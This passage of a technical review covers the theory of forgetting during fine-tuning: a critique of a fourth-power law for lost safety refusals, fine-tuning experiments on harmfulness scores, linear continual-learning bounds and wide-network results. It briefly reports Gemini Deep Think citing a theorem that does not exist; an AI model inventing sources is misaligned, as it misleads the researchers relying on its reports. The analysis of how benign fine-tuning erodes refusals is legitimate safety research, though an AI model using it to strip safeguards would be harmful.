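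The t³ term disappears if the initial orthogonality is exact and F is zero outside the sensitive subspace. No log-probability on the old data then changes in proportion to t. Each changes by about ½wt², where w is its second derivative along the path. For small changes, the KL divergence is half the mean squared change in log-probability, so

forgetting = (t⁴/8) × (mean of w²) + smaller terms.

This has the right power of t, but w has two parts, which can cancel. One comes from the bending of the path, and its mean square is at least γ². The other, which γ does not include, arises if the log-probabilities curve along the straight line in the path's initial direction.

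To see this, we can keep the new loss and replace the old one with 5(a + √(4 + b²) − 2)². At the origin, the replacement has the same value, slope and curvature as 5a², and γ is also the same, so all three parts of the instability condition hold. But the path in the worked example always satisfies a = 2 − √(4 + b²). The replacement is zero everywhere on that curve, so it stays at zero however long training continues.

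A second appendix, on rotation of the sensitive subspace, excludes this case by also requiring γ to be larger than ρ, a constant that grows with the speed of the rotation. Here γ is about 1.6 and ρ is about 3.2. With exact orthogonality and no curvature outside the subspace, γ > ρ is enough to prevent cancellation, and harm grows as t⁴. Springer and colleagues describe the effect of rotation as a constant factor plus lower-order corrections, but rotation can remove the harm altogether.

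If the orthogonality is only approximate, the bound on the drift is negative until t reaches 2√λ_max ε/γ, which is 0.04 for ε = 0.01 and the other values from the worked example. Before then, the small initial overlap can matter more than the bending.

A more cautious abstract appeared in June 2026 in an online listing of *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026), a paper on adversarial attacks that Springer co-wrote. It says that curvature "can" cause drift into sensitive regions, whereas the February paper called the degradation inevitable under the three conditions. But the abstract still describes those conditions as sufficient to guarantee degradation, and they are not sufficient without a further condition like γ > ρ.

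### Lower and upper bounds on the harm

Even with the proof repaired, the fourth-power law is a lower bound on the harm early in training. It gives no upper bound, and it doesn't define how long "early" lasts in a real model. It also doesn't show that fine-tuning is safe when the condition fails. The harm could grow faster than t⁴ through initial overlap, or through higher-order terms left out of the theorem.

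Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove a lower bound for the case of initial overlap. Their model learns a small number of examples by gradient descent on squared error. Consider the gradients of its outputs on those examples, and all the weight changes that combine them. The overlap γ_ov² is the smallest mean squared change in outputs on other data that any such weight change of length 1 can cause. If the outputs on the training examples start with a total error of r, fitting them changes the outputs elsewhere by a mean square of at least a constant times

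(γ_ov r / σ_max)²,

where σ_max is the largest change in the training outputs per unit of movement. Awasthi and colleagues bound the nonlinear remainder explicitly and require r to be small enough that it cannot cancel the main term. This is the step missing from the fourth-power proof.

Their result also shows why a short update can have large side effects. Suppose a linear model must change its output by 1 on an input of length 10. The shortest update that does so has length 0.1. Another input, with a component of 5 in the same direction, then changes its output by 0.5. If both inputs were ten times longer, the update would shrink to 0.01, but the side effect would still be 0.5. However, the bound counts every change in the outputs, including improvements. It also weakens as the number of examples grows, because γ_ov is a minimum over more directions. If the training directions have no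 effect on the old skill at first order, which is the situation Springer and colleagues study, γ_ov is zero and the bound gives no information.

Upper bounds are possible for a modified model. Chen and colleagues derive one for a model smoothed by random noise in its weights. In the standard argument for such smoothing, a score that averages p under noise of standard deviation σ cannot fall below

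Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δθ‖/σ)

after an update Δθ in any direction, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.01, the score stays above 0.5 for every update shorter than 0.023. In a model with 7.6 billion weights, the noise itself has a length of about 870. So the ceiling is real, and covers even hostile fine-tuning, but only over distances that are minute compared with the noise most directions tolerate.

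Testing a model's answers before fine-tuning cannot give an upper bound on how much its earlier skills will erode either. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) conclude that certification requires examining the weights, the update rule or the behaviour of the updated model.

### Experiments with the overlap score

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, on seven datasets. Three were benign: dialogue summaries, random Alpaca examples, and school mathematics problems. Three were "seemingly benign": risky financial advice, bad medical advice, and Alpaca examples that other researchers had selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. The seventh consisted of harmful requests with compliant answers. Gemini-2.5-Flash then rated the harmfulness of the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 AdvBench requests, from 1 (harmless) to 5.

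| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, full | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Random Alpaca | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Selected Alpaca | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
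| Harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Full fine-tuning increased harmfulness in every case, but LoRA training on summaries or mathematics hardly changed LLaMA's score. Springer and colleagues' statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness is therefore too broad. The effect of a dataset also depends heavily on the model. Training on a hundred mathematics problems did almost as much damage to Qwen as training on bad medical advice, but very little to LLaMA.

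Springer and colleagues compute ΔθᵀFΔθ from each finished update and call it the overlap score. Under full fine-tuning, the score was lower for the benign group than for the two advice datasets and the harmful dataset. But the benign group includes the mathematics problems that took Qwen from 1.24 to 3.42, so a low score did not mean that refusals survived. The score may have missed the selected Alpaca examples because of noise from the compression or because Alpaca is varied.

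Springer and colleagues suspect that the score fails under LoRA because LoRA adds new dominant directions ("intruder dimensions") to the weight matrices, which would make a Fisher matrix from the original model a poor guide. The two sets of runs also differ in more than the method, since the LoRA runs made three passes through the data and the full fine-tuning runs made one.

Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk before any safety failure appears. It doesn't require harmful test questions, but it does require the total weight change, Δθ, so someone has to fine-tune the model first. Because the score uses only this total, it cannot distinguish a path that bent into the sensitive subspace from one that headed there from the start.

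The experiments therefore do not test the fourth-power law. Springer and colleagues do not report the initial overlap, γ, or a curve of harm against training time. They consider the curvature term too computationally demanding to calculate. But H_new g is a single Hessian-vector product, which one can estimate from two gradients at nearby points, and Granziol and Juarev computed such products for a model with 1.3 billion weights. A direct test therefore looks feasible, at least for the models in the table.

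### Other explanations for lost refusals

The instability condition assumes that ordinary fine-tuning starts out nearly orthogonal to the directions that matter for safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) give reason to doubt this in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. In five Llama and Qwen models, they identified the main directions in which safety training had changed the weights. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay in those directions. The mathematics training was more effective, and the harmful training more harmful, than when they kept an equally large part of the update in random directions.

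They also trained on a mixture with 20% harmful data and removed the same directions from the update. Harmfulness fell about as fast as when they removed random directions, but mathematical ability fell faster. The chosen directions come from differences between weights, not from a Fisher matrix, so they may not be the theorem's sensitive subspace. But if useful learning relies on the same directions as safety, many harmless datasets will overlap with them from the first step, and harm will grow as t² even without bending.

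Guo and colleagues came closer to testing whether the initial direction matters. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled the gradient of harmful training data, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 least similar. The model answered 52.7% of harmful requests unsafely, against 76.2% after training on 100 random examples. With a different ranking method, training one version of the model on the supposedly safer examples led to more unsafe answers than training on random ones (70.6% against 63.4%). Avoiding examples whose gradients resemble those of harmful data therefore helps somewhat but leaves most of the damage. Later drift would produce this result, but even the examples ranked least similar may have gradients that are not orthogonal to the sensitive subspace.

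They also measured the Fisher matrix for refusals before and after fine-tuning on 100 examples. In one weight matrix of the last layer, its largest eigenvalue rose 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning disrupts a fragile route from recognising a harmful request to refusing it. But they computed the Fisher matrix from fixed refusals, the "correct answer only" shortcut. In a yes-or-no model that refuses with probability p, this estimate is (1 − p)², which rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 when p falls from 0.99 to 0.9. The estimate therefore rises when a model becomes less likely to refuse, whatever the reason, so the increase they measured may be a result of the lost refusals as much as a cause.

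Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, argue that accounts based on gradient geometry do not make clear how the training data shape the outcome. They track the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer and split its first-order change into a "driving force", which depends on whether the new data resemble the model's acceptable or unacceptable answers, and a "rebound force", which pushes a strongly trained model back from its current state. The derivation assumes that how training on one example affects others stays fairly stable during fine-tuning. If no log-probability changes at first order, the two forces cancel or both vanish, so this theory covers the cases of initial overlap that the fourth-power law leaves out.

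It offers another reason refusals can seem to collapse suddenly. Both forces are multiplied by π(1 − π), where π is the probability that the answer is acceptable. This factor is 0.0099 when π is 0.99 and 0.25 when π is 0.5. Under a constant push from the data, a model that almost always refuses will change slowly at first and then up to 25 times faster. Slow onset followed by rapid failure is therefore weak evidence for fourth-power growth.

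Other researchers study the safety training itself. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, so fine-tuning can undo it by altering only those tokens. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues) examines how similar the safety data are to the later fine-tuning data. Both explanations are compatible with drift, since they concern what makes a skill sensitive, not how the weights reach the sensitive region.

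The loss can also extend beyond refusals. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that six models shared information inappropriately after harmless fine-tuning, even though they still did well on standard safety and ability tests. A Fisher matrix built from refusals might miss this failure, because it measures sensitivity only for the prompts and answers used to build it.

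## Theorems on sequences of tasks in linear models

Taylor expansions are reliable only near the starting weights. In a linear model, theorists can calculate the weights exactly after any number of tasks, however far the weights have moved.

In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022), Evron, Moroshko and colleagues study a model that predicts a number w·x from an input x using a list of weights w. A task is a set of inputs with their correct outputs. No task fully determines w, so many values of w fit it perfectly. The model trains on one task until its squared error is zero, then on the next, with no safeguard against forgetting earlier ones. Evron and colleagues also assume joint realizability, meaning that a single w* fits every task perfectly. Forgetting is the average squared error on the tasks seen so far, which equals the average rise in loss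 because each task's error was zero when training on it ended.

The results apply to neural networks only while a network's output stays nearly linear in its weights, but Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues have recently extended the theory to homogeneous deep networks.

### Why fitting a task is a projection

The gradient on a task is always a combination of that task's inputs, so training can move the weights only in the directions those inputs span. The task's solutions form a flat set (a line, a plane or something larger) at right angles to these directions. Gradient descent therefore ends at the solution closest to where it started. In geometry this is an orthogonal projection:

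w_t − w* = P_t (w_{t−1} − w*).

Here w_t is the weight vector after the t-th round of training, and P_t removes the part of the error vector w − w* that lies along the current task's inputs. A projection never lengthens a vector, so the weights never get further from w*. But it can turn the error vector towards the inputs of an older task, which raises the loss on that task.

Suppose a linear model has two weights, both starting at 0. The old task is a single input (1, 0) with the correct output 0, so the model already solves it. The new task is the input (0.71, 0.71), at 45 degrees to the old one, with the correct output 0.71. The weights w* = (0, 1) would solve both tasks, but training moves the weights to the nearest solution of the new task, (0.5, 0.5). The model now outputs 0.5 on the old input, a squared error of 0.25.

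If the angle between the inputs is φ, training on the new task moves the weights a distance of sin φ. A fraction cos φ of this movement lies along the old input. The loss on the old task is therefore

sin²φ cos²φ,

which is the worst case for inputs and a w* of length 1. At 0 degrees the model has nothing new to learn, and at 90 degrees the new learning doesn't affect the old output. The peak is 1/4, at 45 degrees. Evron and colleagues average over both tasks, which gives half these values.

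Larger tasks have several angles between them, known as principal angles. Evron and colleagues prove that two tasks cause no forgetting, whatever their correct outputs, exactly when every principal angle is 0 or 90 degrees. An earlier analysis by Doan and colleagues had suggested that more similar tasks are riskier, but Evron and colleagues trace this to a loose upper bound. Similar tasks do become the riskier ones if training alternates between the two:

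| Angle between the inputs | Worst-case loss on the old task after one round | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| 13° | 0.048 | 0.019 |
| 45° | 0.25 | 0.000001 |
| 80° | 0.029 | practically 0 |

Each projection removes half of the squared error at 45 degrees, so a few rounds are enough, but it removes less than 1% at 5 degrees.

### Arbitrary and cyclic orders

If an adversary chooses the tasks and their order, the model can forget almost everything. Suppose the first task's solutions form a line, and each later task turns this line by one degree. Each projection shortens the error vector by only 0.015%. After 90 turns, the vector has kept 98.6% of its length but points straight along the first task's input. The squared error on that task is then 0.97, out of a maximum of 1. To make the average over all tasks high as well, Evron and colleagues place most of the tasks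 close to the first one. The average forgetting after k tasks is then at least 1 minus a constant times 1/√k. Gradual change is harmful here because each step reduces the error only slightly.

Returning to old tasks prevents this. If the model goes through T tasks in a fixed cycle, Evron and colleagues prove that forgetting after k rounds of training, counting repeats, is at most

T²/√k or T²(d − r)/(2k), whichever is smaller,

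where d is the number of weights and r is the largest number of independent inputs in any task. The theorem requires at least three tasks and more than T cycles. For ten tasks, T²/√k doesn't drop below the trivial limit of 1 until k exceeds 10,000, which means a thousand passes through the whole cycle. The other version is better for small models but says nothing useful about a model with billions of undetermined directions. Kong and colleagues later proved a bound of order T³/k, which would need about a hundred passes. No bound can fall faster than T²/k, since Evron and colleagues construct tasks that are forgotten at that rate.

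These bounds limit the loss but not the distance from w*, which can shrink arbitrarily slowly. If two tasks are one degree apart, the squared distance can still be 74% of its original value after 1,000 rounds of training. The loss on the old task is then about 0.0002, because a solution to one task almost solves the other.

### Random orders and the Kaczmarz method

For tasks drawn at random with repetition, Evron and colleagues proved in 2022 that expected forgetting is at most 9(d − r)/k, where r is now the average number of independent inputs per task. This bound grows with the number of weights, d, which is discouraging for large models. Four years later, researchers showed that the dependence on d was unnecessary.

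Training a linear model to convergence on one-example tasks in sequence is equivalent to a method that Stefan Kaczmarz proposed in 1937 for solving systems of linear equations. The method picks one equation, moves from the current estimate to the nearest solution of that equation, and repeats this with another equation. A task with more examples corresponds to a block of equations.

*From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) showed that fitting any task to convergence is equivalent to one step of stochastic gradient descent on a different loss, half the squared distance from the weights to the task's solution set. The gradient of this loss is the vector from the nearest solution to the current weights, so a step with learning rate 1 lands on that solution. The ordinary loss is at most R² times the new one, where R is the largest factor by which any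 task's inputs can stretch a change in the weights. A bound on the new loss under stochastic gradient descent therefore gives a bound on forgetting.

A rate of 1/k is easy to prove for a randomly chosen round. By Pythagoras' theorem, each projection reduces the squared distance to w* by the square of the length moved. If the weights start at 0, the squared moves therefore add up to at most ‖w*‖², and their average over k rounds is at most ‖w*‖²/k. When the tasks come in random order, the expected squared move in the next round measures how badly the current weights fit a typical task.

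The weights at the end of training are harder to analyse, because the expected loss can rise from one round to the next. Suppose w* = (0, 1) and two tasks have inputs of length 1, one at 10 degrees above the horizontal and the other at 10 degrees below. At weights of 0, the squared error on each task is 0.030. Fitting either task reduces its error to zero but raises the other's to 0.113, so the average rises to 0.057.

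Evron and colleagues obtained a bound of order k^(−1/4) for the final weights that doesn't depend on the number of weights or tasks. Attia, Schliserman and colleagues improved it to k^(−1/2) and asked whether a better bound was possible. Dereziński and Dong reached k^(−3/4) in April 2026, in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size*, and by June they had proved a bound of order 1/k.

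| Date | Source | Rate | Rounds until the rate is 0.01, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Evron and colleagues | k^(−1/4) | 100 million |
| 2025 | Attia and colleagues | k^(−1/2) | 10,000 |
| April 2026 | Dereziński and Dong | k^(−3/4) | about 460 |
| June 2026 | Dereziński and Dong | 1/k | 100 |

The last rate is optimal up to a constant factor, because a construction with just two distinct tasks already causes forgetting of order 1/k.

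Evron and colleagues proved that forgetting falls at least as fast as k^(−1/4) even when a model goes through a randomly shuffled list of tasks only once. They point out that many standard benchmarks, such as Permuted MNIST, implicitly use randomly ordered tasks, so forgetting may fade on a long enough sequence even if the method under test has no effect. Tasks that change gradually would be a harder test, and probably a more realistic one.

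### The proof found by AI

Two AI models produced the 1/k proof, as Dereziński and Dong (2026) recount in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*. For the April result, Dereziński and Dong had reduced the problem to an elementary inequality themselves, and ChatGPT Pro proved the inequality for an exponent of 3/4. But the inequality fails for any exponent above about 0.753, so their reduction was the obstacle to proving the 1/k rate.

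Dereziński and Dong then gave the original question to newer models. ChatGPT Pro worked on it for 93 minutes and answered that it appeared to be an open problem. After several hours, Gemini Deep Think returned an attempted proof with a gap at the crucial step. When asked for the source, it cited a theorem that does not exist. But its answer included a connection with functional analysis that neither researcher knew of. They wrote this up as a conjecture and gave it to ChatGPT, which checked it numerically and then proved it. The researchers verified the proof themselves.

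The key step in the proof is to delete one round of training. Let D_k be the expected squared distance from w* after k random rounds. By Pythagoras' theorem, the expected squared distance moved in the next round is D_k − D_{k+1}, so the proof must bound this difference.

Now take k + 1 random rounds and delete any one of them. What remains is a sequence of k random rounds, so its expected squared distance is D_k, whichever round was deleted. It follows that D_k − D_{k+1} equals the average effect of a deletion over all k + 1 choices. ChatGPT proved that these effects add up to at most 3‖w*‖² for every possible sequence of tasks, however long. Dividing by the number of choices gives

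D_k − D_{k+1} ≤ 3‖w*‖²/(k + 1).

The reason the sum stays bounded is easiest to see with only one direction, where each round multiplies the error by the same number y between 0 and 1. Deleting a round hardly matters if y is close to 1, and if y is much smaller, the other rounds have already removed almost all of the error. To first order in 1 − y, the effects of deleting each round on the error itself sum to (k + 1)(1 − y)y^k, which never exceeds 1.

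Projections in several dimensions are harder because their order matters. The proof replaces each projection B with B + z(I − B), where I is the identity matrix and z is a complex number. The derivative of the product of these matrices at z = 0 is the total first-order effect of the deletions. The product never exceeds 1 in size on the circle |z| = 1, so Cauchy's estimate, a standard result in complex analysis, limits the size of the derivative to 1. The squared distance includes this effect twice, and the second-order effects add at most 1, so the total is at most 3.

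In October 2026, Schliserman and Koren, in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026), gave a proof that also starts from deletions but needs only standard inequalities from convex optimisation. For random task orders and weights that start at 0, they state the result directly as a bound on forgetting:

expected forgetting ≤ 10 R² ‖w*‖²/k.

The loss here is half the squared error. The constant, 10, is twice the 4.5 in their bound on the expected loss on a fresh task, plus 1 for the difference between fresh tasks and those the model has already seen. Since the weights never get further from w*, forgetting cannot exceed ½R²‖w*‖², so the bound is informative only after 20 rounds. Schliserman and Koren also cover linear classification, where the solution sets have flat sides and corners, but their bound there has a larger constant and an extra factor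 of log²k.

### If the tasks conflict

All these rates depend on joint realizability. Without it, forgetting may never diminish. With the earlier pair of losses, (a − 1)² and (a + 1)², training on either to convergence leaves a loss of 4 on the other, no matter how many rounds came before. The compromise a = 0 has a loss of 1 on both.

*PMF-CL* (Nair, Eryilmaz and Liu, 2026) therefore replaces the goal of zero forgetting with Pareto optimality, which means that no other weights do better on one task without doing worse on another. For linear regression, its method reaches the same weights as joint training on all the tasks, regardless of their order. This works because a sum of quadratic losses is also quadratic, so the method only has to store one curvature matrix and the location of the minimum. This takes memory of order d², which doesn't grow with the number of tasks. For a large model,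 though, the matrix would be as impractical to store as the full Fisher matrix. Replay in language models avoids storing such a matrix by keeping examples instead.

For other losses, Nair and colleagues can bound the forgetting only if they have a quadratic function that lies above each task's loss and touches it at its minimum. The bound is loose if those quadratics lie far above the losses.

Joint realizability is reasonable to assume when a model has many more weights than training examples and the data contain no contradictions. It is much less plausible when the new task is meant to change an old answer. If fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse requests it used to fulfil, no weights can satisfy both tasks, and the training is meant to cause some "forgetting".

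### If the data are noisy

A model with enough weights can fit noisy answers perfectly, so joint realizability may hold on the training data even if the fitted weights are wrong. *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case with random inputs. It measures the squared distance between the learned weights and each task's true weights, averaged over tasks, rather than forgetting. This distance determines the error on new examples.

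Suppose that all tasks share the same true weights w*, that each task has α examples per weight, with α below 1, and that the inputs have variance 1. If the model starts at 0 and fits each of T tasks exactly, its error is

(1 − α)^T ‖w*‖² + (v/(1 − α)) (1 − (1 − α)^T),

where v is the variance of the noise in the answers. The first term vanishes as the model learns more tasks, but the second grows towards v/(1 − α). With half as many examples as weights, the error tends to 2v. If v is 1 and ‖w*‖² is also 1, the model ends up twice as far from the truth, in squared distance, as if it had never been trained. More tasks don't help, because the model fits the noise of each new task from scratch.

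An L2 penalty discourages large changes to the weights by adding λd‖w − w_{t−1}‖² to the loss on each task, treating all the weights alike. With a strong penalty, each task moves the weights only slightly, and the noise of many tasks averages out. Karpel and colleagues prove that the best fixed strength λ for T tasks grows in proportion to T/ln T, so the penalty should be about 33 times stronger for 1,000 tasks than for 10. If all tasks share the same true weights, the error with this choice of λ keeps falling as the number of tasks increases.

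The analysis also covers true weights that vary randomly from task to task around a common average. With the best penalty, the model converges to that average, which leaves an error equal to the variation between tasks. With any fixed penalty, adding tasks eventually makes the average error worse. So a penalty that worked well over ten rounds of fine-tuning may be too weak for a hundred.

Stopping training early on each task has almost the same effect as an L2 penalty. In *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, Karpel and Soudry (2026) prove that if each of T tasks gets a fixed number of gradient steps, N, the best learning rate shrinks in proportion to ln T/(NT). The best rate for 1,000 tasks is therefore about 3% of the best rate for 10. When there are many tasks, the resulting error is close to that of the best L2 penalty,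 and training takes less compute because the model never has to converge. In both papers' experiments, small neural networks trained on MNIST digits behaved similarly.

However, Karpel and Soudry prove that an equal penalty on every weight can fail when the solution differs from the starting weights in only a few places. A full d × d penalty matrix can in principle prevent forgetting entirely when the tasks are compatible. It needs the same order of memory as Nair and colleagues' method.

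### Whether more weights help

Random high-dimensional vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, which suggests that unrelated tasks interfere less in larger models. Goldfarb and Hand prove this for two tasks in *Analysis of Overparameterization in Continual Learning under a Linear Model* (2025). In their setup, the answers depend on d hidden factors, but the model's inputs are p noisy features of those factors, with one weight per feature. The second task has the same answers as the first, but a random rotation scrambles its features, much as Permuted MNIST scrambles pixels.

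Goldfarb and Hand compare the forgetting caused by the second task with how much the model had learned from the first. With n examples per task, this ratio is at most

78√(n/p) / (1 − 72√(d/n) − 18n/p)

with high probability, provided that p is at least 20n and the noise is not too strong. As p grows, the ratio goes to zero without any penalty, replay or other protection.

The constants are large, though, so the theorem is more useful for showing a trend than for predicting how much a model will forget. The denominator is positive only with more than 5,184 examples per hidden factor, and the bound falls below 1 only with more than 6,084 weights per example. With 20,736 examples per factor and a million weights per example, the bound guarantees that the model loses no more than 16% of what it learned.

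The random rotation also matters as much as the number of weights. Adding a billion weights that neither task uses leaves the loss in the 45-degree example at 0.25. Extra weights help when they bring the tasks' inputs closer to right angles, which may not happen for two related tasks such as general programming and programming in one language.

### Fine-tuning once

Fine-tuning a pretrained model once is the case k = 2, with pretraining as the first task. The bound 10R²‖w*‖²/k is then ten times the trivial limit, so it is useless. More fine-tuning on the same data doesn't give the better rates either. In the 45-degree example, the loss on the old task stays at 0.25 however many times the model trains on the new one.

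The same is true of a long series of different fine-tuning tasks if the model never returns to its pretraining data. The random-order theorems assume that every task is drawn from the same pool, but pretraining always comes first. The weights can converge to a solution that fits all the later tasks but not the pretraining task.

The two-task result does apply. Suppose a linear model fits its old data perfectly, and let D be the distance from its weights to the nearest weights that solve both tasks. Fine-tuning to convergence then raises the squared error on the old task by at most R²D²/4. This bound holds for any number of weights and any angles, but finding D generally requires the old data.

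If the old inputs are available, D is unnecessary, because the quadratic formula ½ΔθᵀHΔθ gives the exact rise in loss for a linear model that starts with zero error. The largest-eigenvalue bound then holds without a remainder term.

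## Theorems for neural networks

A neural network's output is not linear in its weights, so the theory of linear models describes it only approximately. The approximation is best when the network is very wide and its weights change little.

### Very wide networks

For a small change in the weights, the output on an input x is roughly

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + φ(x) · (θ − θ₀).

Here φ(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, taken at their starting values θ₀. It lists how strongly the output responds to each weight. In a very wide network, each weight needs to move only slightly to fit the data, so φ(x) hardly changes during training. Theorists call this the kernel regime, after the neural tangent kernel, the table of inner products φ(x) · φ(x′). A network in this regime is a linear model with φ(x) in place of x, so the results on projections also apply to it.

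Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, use this to calculate forgetting, which they measure as the sum of squared changes in the old outputs. They find the perpendicular weight directions to which the old outputs respond, and the same for the new outputs. The overlap matrix holds the inner products between the two sets of directions, and its singular values are the cosines of the principal angles between the tasks. After one new task, forgetting is at most

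σ² cos²α ‖Δθ‖²,

where σ is the largest factor by which the old φ(x) can stretch a weight change and α is the smallest principal angle.

The earlier claim that more similar tasks are riskier rests on this loose bound. The claim holds if the length of the update is fixed, but a model that has already learned a very similar task usually needs only a short update. Similar inputs are risky mainly when their correct answers conflict, because the update is then both long and aligned.

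For several later tasks, Doan and colleagues add up one such term per task, but the sum can be too low to bound the loss. If σ and cos α are both 1 and two later tasks each raise an old output by 1, the squared change is 4, but the two terms add up to 2. Multiplying the sum by the number of later tasks makes the bound valid.

### A network with one trained layer

Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2026), in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, work out how much data and width a specific network needs for a specific family of tasks. Formulas with overlap matrices don't show this directly. The network has m hidden units, each of which squares a weighted sum of the d inputs, and the output adds these squares with fixed signs.

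Every task has two classes. One consists of noisy points around μ₊ and −μ₊, the other of noisy points around μ₋ and −μ₋, with μ₊ and μ₋ at right angles. This is a version of the XOR problem, which no linear classifier can solve. Centres from different tasks are also at right angles, and the noise is weak. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y × output), where y is the correct label, 1 or −1.

The network trains on K tasks in sequence, with N gradient steps and n examples for each. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the rise in the training loss of an old task is at most

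ηN√K / (d√n) + ηN√K / (d² × a power of log d) + (ηN)²K² / √m,

where η is the learning rate. The theorem assumes that ηN is about d², n about d²K and m at least about d⁸K⁴.

The first term comes from sampling noise in the later tasks. In the kernel regime, each later task changes the output on an old input x by an amount proportional to xᵀAx, where A is the average of y x′x′ᵀ over the new examples x′ with labels y. With unlimited data, the noise of the two classes cancels in A, leaving only the new centres, which are at right angles to the old ones. With few examples, the noise doesn't fully cancel, and A also acts on the directions of the old centres. More data for the new tasks therefore reduces forgetting of the old one, and four times as many examples halve this term.

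The second term remains even with unlimited data and width, because the noise in the old inputs overlaps slightly with the new centres. The third term accounts for the network's departure from linear behaviour. It quadruples if the number of steps doubles, and halves if the network becomes four times as wide. With the required values of N, n and m, the total shrinks only as a power of 1/log d, so the guarantee is strong only when d is very large.

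The required width is also unrealistic: ignoring constants and logarithms, three tasks with ten inputs would need about eight billion hidden units. In Taheri and colleagues' experiments, widening a network from 100 to 10,000 units helped, but most of the benefit came before 1,000. The other trends also appeared in networks much smaller than the theorem covers, including some with other activations and losses. With six tasks, doubling the steps per task from 2,000 to 4,000 lowered the initial loss on the first task but made it rise more afterwards.

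Forgetting on fresh examples also includes the gap between test and training loss on the old task after all the later training. For a smooth loss with slope at most 1 and a wide enough network, this gap is at most of order ηN/n, where n is the number of examples of the old task. The bound is therefore weaker for a skill learned from few examples.

Taheri and colleagues also prove that an L2 penalty on moving away from the previous weights gives no fundamental improvement here. The gradient is practically constant during each task in this regime, so the penalty only shortens the update. With a penalty strength of λ, the update is as long as if the learning rate were multiplied by

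(1 − (1 − ηλ)^N) / (ηλN).

If ηλ is 0.01, this factor is 0.63 for 100 steps and 0.10 for 1,000. A lower learning rate would have the same effect. The result doesn't cover penalties that are stronger on some weights than on others, or networks that learn new features.

### Deep networks and curved solution sets

*Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the kernel approximation. It studies models in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^r. A ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms has this property, with r = L.

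The model learns one task at a time, minimising the logistic loss plus λ times the squared distance from the previous weights. As λ approaches zero, the weights grow without limit because the logistic loss never reaches zero, but their direction approaches that of the weights produced by a simpler process. For each new task, this process moves the current weights to the nearest point in the task's margin set, which is the set of weights that give y × output ≥ 1 on every training example. This move is again a projection.

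In a linear model, margin sets are convex, and projecting onto a convex set never takes the weights further from a joint solution. A neural network's margin sets can be curved or split into separate pieces, so several points may be equally near the current weights, and projecting onto a nearest point can be a poor choice for the other tasks.

Schliserman and colleagues show how badly this can go with only four weights, u₁, v₁, u₂ and v₂, and the output

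(u₁² − v₁²)x₁ + (u₂² − v₂²)x₂.

There are two tasks, each with a single example labeled 1. In a slightly simplified version, the inputs are (1/9, 1) and (1/9, −1). Setting u₁ to 3 and the other weights to 0 gives an output of 1 on both, so the tasks are jointly realizable.

Suppose all the weights start at 0. To solve the first task through u₁ alone, the weights must move a distance of 3, but through u₂ they need to move only 1. The projection therefore sets u₂ to 1. This makes the output on the second task −1, and the cheapest repair raises v₂ and lowers u₂. The repair undoes the first task, and so on:

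| After training on | u₂ | v₂ | Output on task 1 | Output on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Task 2 | 0.50 | 1.12 | −1 | 1 |
| Task 1 | 1.22 | 0.70 | 1 | −1 |
| Task 2 | 0.84 | 1.30 | −1 | 1 |

The weights u₁ and v₁ stay at 0 forever. Every joint solution needs u₁ to be at least 3, so the model always stays at least 3 away from any joint solution, and its hinge loss on the previous task is always 2. A linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ trained on the same two examples also starts with a loss of almost 2 on the other task, but the loss falls to 0.17 after 100 rounds and 0.015 after 200.

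The published version uses slightly different inputs, and the failure persists over a range of inputs and for any task order. It can also occur from other starting points. So joint realizability and endless repetition are enough to eliminate forgetting in linear models, but not in networks in general. Training on both tasks together would avoid the failure, and the example doesn't show that large networks usually get stuck like this.

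### A guarantee near a joint solution

Forgetting does shrink exponentially if training starts close enough to a suitable joint solution Θ*. Schliserman and colleagues assume that the slope of the output with respect to the weights is at most G and its curvature at most β. If M tasks come in random order, the expected distance to the nearest joint solution after k rounds is at most

exp(−kρ²/(4M)) × the initial distance, where ρ = r/(G‖Θ*‖).

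For a fixed cycle, M² replaces M. The hinge loss on any task is at most G times the distance.

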